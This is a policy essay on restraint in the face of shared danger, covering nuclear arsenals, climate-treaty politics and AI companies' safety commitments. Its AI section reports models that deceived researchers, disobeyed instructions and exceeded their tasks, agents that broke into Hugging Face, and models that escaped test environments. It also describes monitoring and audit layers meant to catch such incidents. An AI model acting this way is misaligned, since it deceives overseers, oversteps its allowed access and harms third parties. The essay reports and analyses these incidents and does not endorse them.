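All nine nuclear-armed states are improving their arsenals. The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s but instead raised the ceiling to 260. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years.

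Spending on a nuclear weapons programme is hard to stop once it has begun. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than planned. Kristensen and Korda report that officials had dismissed alternatives that looked workable and might have been far cheaper. Russia hasn't given up its new Sarmat missile, though it is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

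Some of the new plans could also weaken the link between a leader's decision to attack and the leader's own death. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is rewriting its guidance to put more emphasis on short-range weapons and limited nuclear strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants options for regional crises in which American interests are "non-existential". The head of US Strategic Command says the aim is to deter others from using such weapons first. The new guidance may also put less emphasis on damage limitation, which would remove one reason to build more long-range missiles. But a president who expects only a small reply to a small strike has much less to fear from ordering one, and nobody knows whether the reply would stay small.

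## Why fossil fuel producers and their governments held back on climate

Shulman's argument gives little reason to expect restraint from coal owners or the ministers who license their mines, because both groups will mostly escape the harm from climate change. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but yearly fossil emissions have since risen by more than 60 per cent.

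Many economists blame this failure on free riding between countries, while many political scientists put more weight on political conflicts within countries, which the owners of coal, oil and gas have usually won. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A treaty that bound every country would stop free riding, but a government that relies on its oil industry for votes or revenue might still refuse to sign it.

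### Why climate treaties stay small or shallow

There is no world government to force a country to join a treaty or stay in one. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which environmental treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose the world has 100 identical countries, and each can make a cut in emissions that costs it $10 billion. Each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of $4 billion. No country will act alone, because it would pay $10 billion to get $4 billion. But if three countries agree to act together, each pays $10 billion and gets $12 billion. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then get only $8 billion each and would stop making cuts too. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gets $12 billion without paying,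 and its own cut would bring it only another $4 billion.

Only three countries therefore join the treaty, and the world gains about $1.2 trillion. If all 100 countries made the emissions cut, the world would gain $39 trillion.

More countries join a treaty when there is less to gain from it. If each cut is worth only $0.11 billion to each country, 91 countries must act together before any of them recovers its costs. A treaty with 91 members is then self-enforcing, but even a perfect treaty would gain the world only $100 billion. Members could attract more countries by punishing outsiders, but the punishment often hurts the members too, so outsiders may not believe the threat.

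The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for industrial countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, because each could choose its own target and would face no penalty for missing it.

### A fight inside each country

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think the main obstacle to climate policy is that it makes some people in each country richer and others poorer. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argue that governments don't behave as if free riding were their main worry. If it were, governments would do little until a treaty restrained the others, and do less when another country dropped out. But Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, before there was any climate treaty, and the Europeans and the Japanese ratified Kyoto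 even after President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe climate politics as a contest between owners of different assets. Cutting emissions lowers the value of coal plants and oil fields, while unchecked climate change lowers the value of property such as beach houses. The contest becomes "existential" when somebody's property could end up worthless. An oil company can live with a small tax, but it has reason to spend heavily to stop a law that would leave $50 billion of its oil in the ground. The balance of power can shift as floods threaten more property and companies build more wind farms. Green writes in *Existential Politics* that, for now, the owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil assets, who could lose trillions of dollars.

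Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, disputed the case against free riding as an explanation for weak climate policy. They argued that a free rider may still act first and need not copy other countries. Finland, for example, may benefit enough from its own carbon tax, including the revenue, to want a small one whatever other countries do. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does Europe the same harm whether or not the Americans cut their emissions, an American withdrawal gives Europe no reason to change course. The theories of free riding and domestic conflict both imply that every country does too little. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, replied that the evidence for free riding was still missing.

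Country size is a better test of the free-riding explanation. If free riding were the main problem, large countries would have the strictest climate policies, because they keep more of the benefit of their own emissions cuts. Yet Sweden, with fewer than 11 million people, has one of the world's highest carbon taxes, and the United States has no national carbon price. Carbon prices worldwide in 2020 also didn't show the pattern that free riding would produce.

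Fuel subsidies are even harder to explain by free riding. A country that wanted to leave the work to others could decline to tax carbon without also spending public money to help its citizens burn more fuel. Yet the International Monetary Fund counted about $1.3 trillion of direct fossil fuel subsidies in 2022. A government that ended them would save money even if no other country acted, so the obstacle must be domestic. Producers aren't always to blame. Drivers and poor households also fight to keep fuel cheap, and in 2019 protesters forced Ecuador's government to restore its fuel subsidies.

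Some evidence suggests that voters care about what other countries do. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. Hearing that a foreign government had made an unconditional promise to act increased people's support for stronger policies in their own country. An offer to act if others did too had no such effect, although it should reassure anyone worried about free riders.

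The subsidies are the strongest evidence that domestic conflict blocks even policies that would pay for themselves. Free riding probably matters more for policies that are expensive at home, and it makes the domestic conflict harder to resolve. Closing an American coal mine hurts miners, who can vote in American elections, while most of the climate benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, who can't.

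### Shared losses in the laboratory

Governments might cooperate better if they were sure to share the loss from failing. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea with 180 German students in groups of six. Each student got €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group's fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they would lose it all with a probability they knew from the start.

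| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Expected savings if nobody pays | Savings if everyone pays a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | €20 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, the students were right not to pay, because meeting the target cost more than the expected loss it prevented. When the risk was 90 per cent, students who all paid a fair share kept five times as much as they could expect to keep if nobody paid, but half of the groups still failed to meet the target. A student could keep more by giving less if the others made up the difference.

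Countries don't know how much warming would set off a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

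When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. All ten succeeded when they knew the number needed but not the exact loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, the groups bought only 77 chips on average, and all ten failed. Another ten groups, who knew neither the number needed nor the loss, also failed.

The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and the other nine students buy 135. The last student can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on the remaining 15 chips. If the threshold is unknown, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. With the usual payment of 5 cents, a student gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The group gets €2, so everyone would be better off if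 everyone bought more.

When the students didn't know the threshold, they on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 between them and bought 77. Barrett and Dannenberg noted that countries had likewise pledged less than their own climate goal required. Frontier AI poses a similar problem because nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it.

Better science would help if it located the threshold precisely enough. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, every group failed when the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, but four in ten succeeded when the range was 145 to 155. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) started groups with a very uncertain threshold and warned some of them halfway through. A precise warning more than doubled the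 chance of avoiding the loss, while a vague one made no difference.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers next tested how 750 players responded to a warning that the danger was closer than they had thought. Players paid considerably more after the warning, though perhaps not enough to avoid the danger. Before any warning, uncertainty about the threshold didn't clearly reduce what groups paid when the average target was low, so uncertainty may do less harm when avoiding the danger costs less.

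These games show that a shared loss isn't always enough to make people cooperate, even when they can communicate and will suffer the loss within the hour. We can't use them to estimate how often governments would succeed, because a student risks a few euros and decides alone, while a minister has to satisfy voters, companies and a finance ministry over many years. Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that Milinski is nevertheless convinced that the games capture the basic interaction at climate talks. They may capture free riding, but they can't test the theory of domestic conflict, because none of the students had a fossil fuel business to protect.

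### What the producers did

In 1989 oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Its members included Exxon, Shell, BP and Ford. The coalition told politicians and journalists that the science was too uncertain to act on. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". The draft also had a section rebutting the sceptics' arguments, but the coalition left it out of the final version.

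In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. A few months later, an industry campaign allied with the Global Climate Coalition spent about $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto treaty, with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The producers used other people's worries about free riding to win a domestic fight. In 2001 State Department officials wrote, in notes for a meeting with the coalition, that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. BP, Shell and Ford had left by then, and the coalition closed in 2002.

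The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying the US Congress about climate bills between 2000 and 2016. Electric utilities spent about $554 million and fossil fuel companies about $370 million, compared with $79 million for renewable energy companies and $48 million for environmental groups.

These totals include lobbying for climate laws as well as against them, so they don't show what the money achieved. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure its effect on a 2009 bill to cap American emissions. They used share prices to estimate which companies would gain or lose, and concluded that lobbying by all sides lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The bill passed the House of Representatives by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe what would have happened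 without the lobbying. But the House vote was close enough that even a modest effect could have mattered.

Many governments are producers themselves. State-owned companies pump more than half of the world's oil, and the Saudi government gets over half of its revenue from oil. Saudi leaders live in one of the hottest countries on Earth, so warming threatens them too, but they would feel the loss of oil money much sooner. Pacific islanders could lose their entire countries, so they have strong reason to want deep cuts in global emissions. But they produce well under 0.1 per cent of those emissions, so cutting their own would hardly reduce the danger.

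### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chemical companies did give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak to justify strict controls. It also cut back research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely.

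Concern about CFCs grew after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on the chemicals. The following year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making them.

DuPont's incentives had changed too. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, and it was better placed than most of its rivals to develop substitutes, which would sell for more. DuPont could have lost business to foreign competitors if only the United States limited CFCs, but worldwide limits would create a market for its substitutes.

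Governments also had less reason to free ride with CFCs than they have with carbon dioxide. American officials estimated that the United States would gain by cutting its CFCs even if no other country did, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. The case was weaker for poorer countries, so the treaty gave them more time, and richer members later paid for much of their switch.

The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if countries would lose more from such a ban than they would gain by free riding, each will want to join as long as it expects the others to do the same. In the earlier example, the fourth country would lose $6 billion by joining the treaty, so it would join if staying out cost it more than that in lost trade. Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out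 nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers.

An oil company would find it much harder to do what DuPont did, because nearly all of its income comes from oil and gas, and its drilling skills are little use for making solar panels. A government that refused to buy fuel from countries outside a climate treaty could also have left its citizens without petrol, at least before there was a cheap alternative.

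### What cheap solar power changed

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number manufacturers have made. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent. Germany helped start the decline in 2000 by guaranteeing high prices for solar power, and Chinese factories then made panels much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from large new solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2024, and battery storage about 93 per cent cheaper.

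People now buy solar panels even if they don't care about the climate. Texas has become one of the largest producers of solar power in the United States, although its leaders oppose most climate policy. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because grid power was expensive and unreliable. Free riding is much less of a problem when clean energy is also cheaper, since a country gains by choosing it whatever other countries do.

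Clean electricity met all of the growth in global power demand in 2025, according to Beament's *World goes over climate cliff* (2026). Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) credits solar, wind and electric vehicles with meeting two-thirds of the growth in total energy demand. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles. Total global carbon dioxide emissions have grown by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before.

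New industries can also create new lobbies, as Colgan and colleagues would expect, but these lobbies don't always win. The tax credits in America's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 brought many clean-energy factories to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect the credits. In July, nearly all of the 21 voted for a law that ended many of the credits early.

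Cheap solar power also gives owners of existing oil wells no reason to stop pumping. If drivers switch to electric cars, the price of oil falls, and other buyers burn some of the oil the drivers no longer need. Steelmakers, airlines and cement companies still have few clean alternatives as cheap as what they use now.

### The position in late 2026

Despite the small fall in fossil emissions in 2026, the Global Carbon Project expects emissions from coal to rise by 0.6 per cent and India's fossil emissions by 4.4 per cent. Emissions from fires and forest loss have also risen. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity will emit more CO2 in 2026 than any year before*, points out that total carbon dioxide emissions will therefore reach a record.

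Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Warming would be 2.6°C if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 1.9°C if they kept all their promises, including long-term ones. The UN estimates 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under national pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Before the Paris Agreement, Climate Action Tracker had projected about 3.6°C. Most of the improvement came before 2021, and the outlook has hardly changed since.

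The UN Environment Programme now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. Its summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the new national pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

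The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and President Trump announced the same month that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention. In February the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. Even so, American emissions will probably fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, mainly because the country is burning less coal after a spike in 2025.

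The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without agreement on its main text. Governments decide by consensus at these meetings, so a few can block the rest. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says a small group of countries had blocked such language.

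Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union instead. They report it threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak funding promises. Free riding alone doesn't explain this quarrel, because a free rider could have signed either version and then done nothing without penalty. Fossil fuel producers had more reason to fight over the wording, because a worldwide commitment to move away from their product could discourage investors and help their opponents at home.

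Outside the formal talks, where they didn't need anyone else's consent, about 80 countries backed a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035.

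## What AI companies have done about the danger they describe

The heads of several AI companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they continue to develop the technology. Their companies' actions to reduce the danger are better evidence of restraint than the warnings, but only if an unconcerned company would have had no reason to act the same way. Even an unconcerned company wants to avoid lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws, so much of what AI companies have done for safety is hard to interpret.

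### Promises to stop

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the three and finds much the same design in each. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities during training and before and after release. If a model has such an ability and the safeguards are too weak to manage it, the company is supposed to halt development or deployment.

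The rule about halting is the one most likely to make a company fall behind its competitors, and companies have loosened it. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such a commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

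Kaplan may be right about the effect of a lone pause. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. If a company can rewrite its promise before having to act on it, neither outsiders nor rivals who might have paused in return can rely on that promise.

Companies have also failed to keep less demanding promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. *Fortune* later reported that the team assigned to this work never received anything close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

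The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks within limits. Musk's xAI published a draft framework and then missed its own deadline for the final version. Google released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published a detailed safety report, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and neither it nor xAI faced a penalty.

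In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI is still competing, and it decides for itself whether any rival qualifies.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that became enormous, although nobody knew then how much that was worth.

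In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Similar abilities reached the public in June, when the company released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public model in the Mythos class.

OpenAI faced a similar decision that August, when it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may have been the first public case of a frontier company delaying a model specifically because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

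The tests confirmed the fear, and on 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), meaning that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful use, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses got access at first, so that they could fix their own weaknesses.

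OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first public warning. The model's Critical rating, the highest in OpenAI's framework, made the launch slower and more expensive but didn't prevent it. The framework allows this because it requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model rather than a ban. But OpenAI both rated the danger and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, when it had a valuable product to release.

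On 28 September OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

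The cancellation was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI had already paid to build the model, but it was temporary, because OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by the start of December. A company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also have cancelled the model. Customers who let an assistant read their email don't want it to lie to them or open other apps without permission, and OpenAI's agents had already caused a scandal by breaking into Hugging Face.

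Companies can also hold back discoveries. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), about weaknesses their models had found in encryption methods. The two rivals had told the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause this research, but the statement announced no pause. Neither company sells attacks on encryption, so they lose some scientific credit but hardly any revenue by keeping the findings private, which is less than they would have lost by pausing the research.

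### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he thinks safety research alone is no longer enough. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him because OpenAI's agents worked together on targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

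The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that more capable agents with equally bad aims could do far more. He thought that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

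His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

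Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The other steps depend on people Amodei doesn't control. He notes that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a pact to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement.

Letting evaluators work inside an AI company is a real concession, because they could learn trade secrets or publish an embarrassing report. An evaluator who sees a training run can also tell better than any outsider whether the company is pacing, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need this kind of early detection to trust each other. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisor away, and the supervisor's agency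 can order it to change what it is doing. An AI company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can end the arrangement or ignore their advice, and their presence doesn't slow AI development.

Supporting the other steps requires Anthropic to give up much less. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the developers' commercial advantage or America's lead. If every company slows by the same amount, each keeps its place and has a lower chance of being destroyed. Self-interest alone could therefore lead a company to support such a rule, and the same is true of Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who also called for slower development that month. Their support is useful because it gives politicians less reason to fear a fight with the industry, but it isn't evidence that any of them would slow down alone.

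OpenAI has since argued, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory or company. This is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it also means that OpenAI doesn't have to slow down while it waits for their decision.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. By then, evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and the company had taken other voluntary steps towards the same principles. Amodei hoped to formalise these steps over time, but until Anthropic does so, it can reverse them, as it reversed its promise to pause.

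Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't tie that promise to any test result, so it is weaker than the one in Anthropic's original framework, which specified in advance what would make the company halt.

### The race to the top

Anthropic builds the technology it warns about. Amodei defends this by arguing that its presence makes the other companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". In his view, the risk from AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Rivals can copy the safety methods that a careful company publishes, and if that company also succeeds commercially, they can't say that caution is unaffordable.

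The sequel describes one way this works. Many people join Anthropic partly because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure.

AI companies could plausibly copy a rival's safety practices to avoid losing recruits, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But this pressure should work best for practices that take little time or money to copy. A company might well write a safety framework to avoid losing ten good recruits. It would be much less likely to give up six months of development for them, since it would also lose recruits by falling behind.

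Companies also follow each other in weakening safety commitments. OpenAI's 2025 clause allows it to lower its requirements if a rival has lower ones, and Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it abandoned its promise to pause. The spread of safety frameworks from one company in 2023 to twelve in 2025 supports Amodei's argument, but the weakening of the rules about halting counts against it.

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the argument. A leading company has more influence over the others, but its lead also makes rivals work harder to catch up, which speeds up the field. Suppose each extra year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If Anthropic's success brings dangerous AI forward by two years, the risk rises by 23 per cent. Anthropic's example would then have to make the whole industry about 19 per cent safer to cancel the harm. If its success brings dangerous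 AI forward by only three months, an improvement of less than 3 per cent would be enough.

Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also says a company can start a race to the top without leading, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for being in front, because a company in second or third place could keep some of its influence over the others while doing less to hurry them.

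On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who worry about AI, and others who want AI to develop faster. The statement is right that Anthropic is speeding up the development of the AI it fears. But whether the world would be safer without Anthropic depends on how differently its rivals would have acted.

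### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, their first joint safety agreement since AI agents began breaking into other people's systems. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for the companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump also signed. The accord covers AI in general, despite its name. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply the term Trump prefers.

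The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal review team** checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
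- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses independently whether the controls work.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model under test breaks into another company's server, the monitoring should detect it. If the monitoring fails, the review team or the auditor should discover the failure, and the directors should hear about it even if the managers would rather they didn't. These checks could have mattered at OpenAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

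The five developers with the most computing power all signed the accord, so it covers most frontier AI development. No Chinese company signed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could make later agreements easier.

The accord does more to identify problems than to determine how companies respond to them. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company has chosen to accept a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the directors learn of a danger and approve the launch anyway, the accord gives outsiders no new power to stop them. It also creates no new legal duties and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an auditor who assesses controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day.

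Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei and Zuckerberg both told reporters that it was only a start, and Zuckerberg presented it in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) as something the whole industry could agree on. Because the two men see the danger so differently, an agreement that satisfies both probably requires little that either company was unwilling to do already.

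Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues that the industry should not police itself at all. He has good grounds, because the companies wrote their own safety frameworks, judged their own compliance and changed the frameworks when the rules became inconvenient. In May, when the White House was considering a group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the idea as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), *White House working group on AI*).

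Self-policing is faster than legislation, since a company can hire an auditor next week, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The accord would do harm if politicians treated it as a reason not to legislate, and some seem inclined to. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the same occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI wants the government to decide the pace of AI, but the government wants the companies to police themselves, so competition will go on setting the pace until one of them changes its mind.

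### What companies spend on politics

AI companies say they want rules, and they also spend money to influence them. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic spent $720,000 in 2024, and Meta spent over $24 million, though much of Meta's lobbying concerned its social networks.

AI companies have begun to spend far more on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was among its largest donors, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund says it wants one national framework instead of fifty sets of state rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was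 putting another $65 million into its own political groups.

Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The gift was a little over a tenth of the combined funds of Leading the Future and Meta's groups. It is still one of the clearer cases of an AI company doing something that could hurt its own business, since the candidates it supports may pass laws that restrict Anthropic. Those laws would restrict its rivals too, however, so a company that wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone would also make such a gift.

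The companies' positions on particular laws reveal more than their general support for regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before harm occurred, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder replacement, the transparency law that now protects some whistleblowers.

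The industry has also had success in Washington. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their new models for a voluntary review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order cut the review period to 30 days from the 90 in an earlier version, and that *Politico* called this a victory for the industry. A 90-day review would have delayed a launch for longer than OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own worries.

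### Who could order a slowdown

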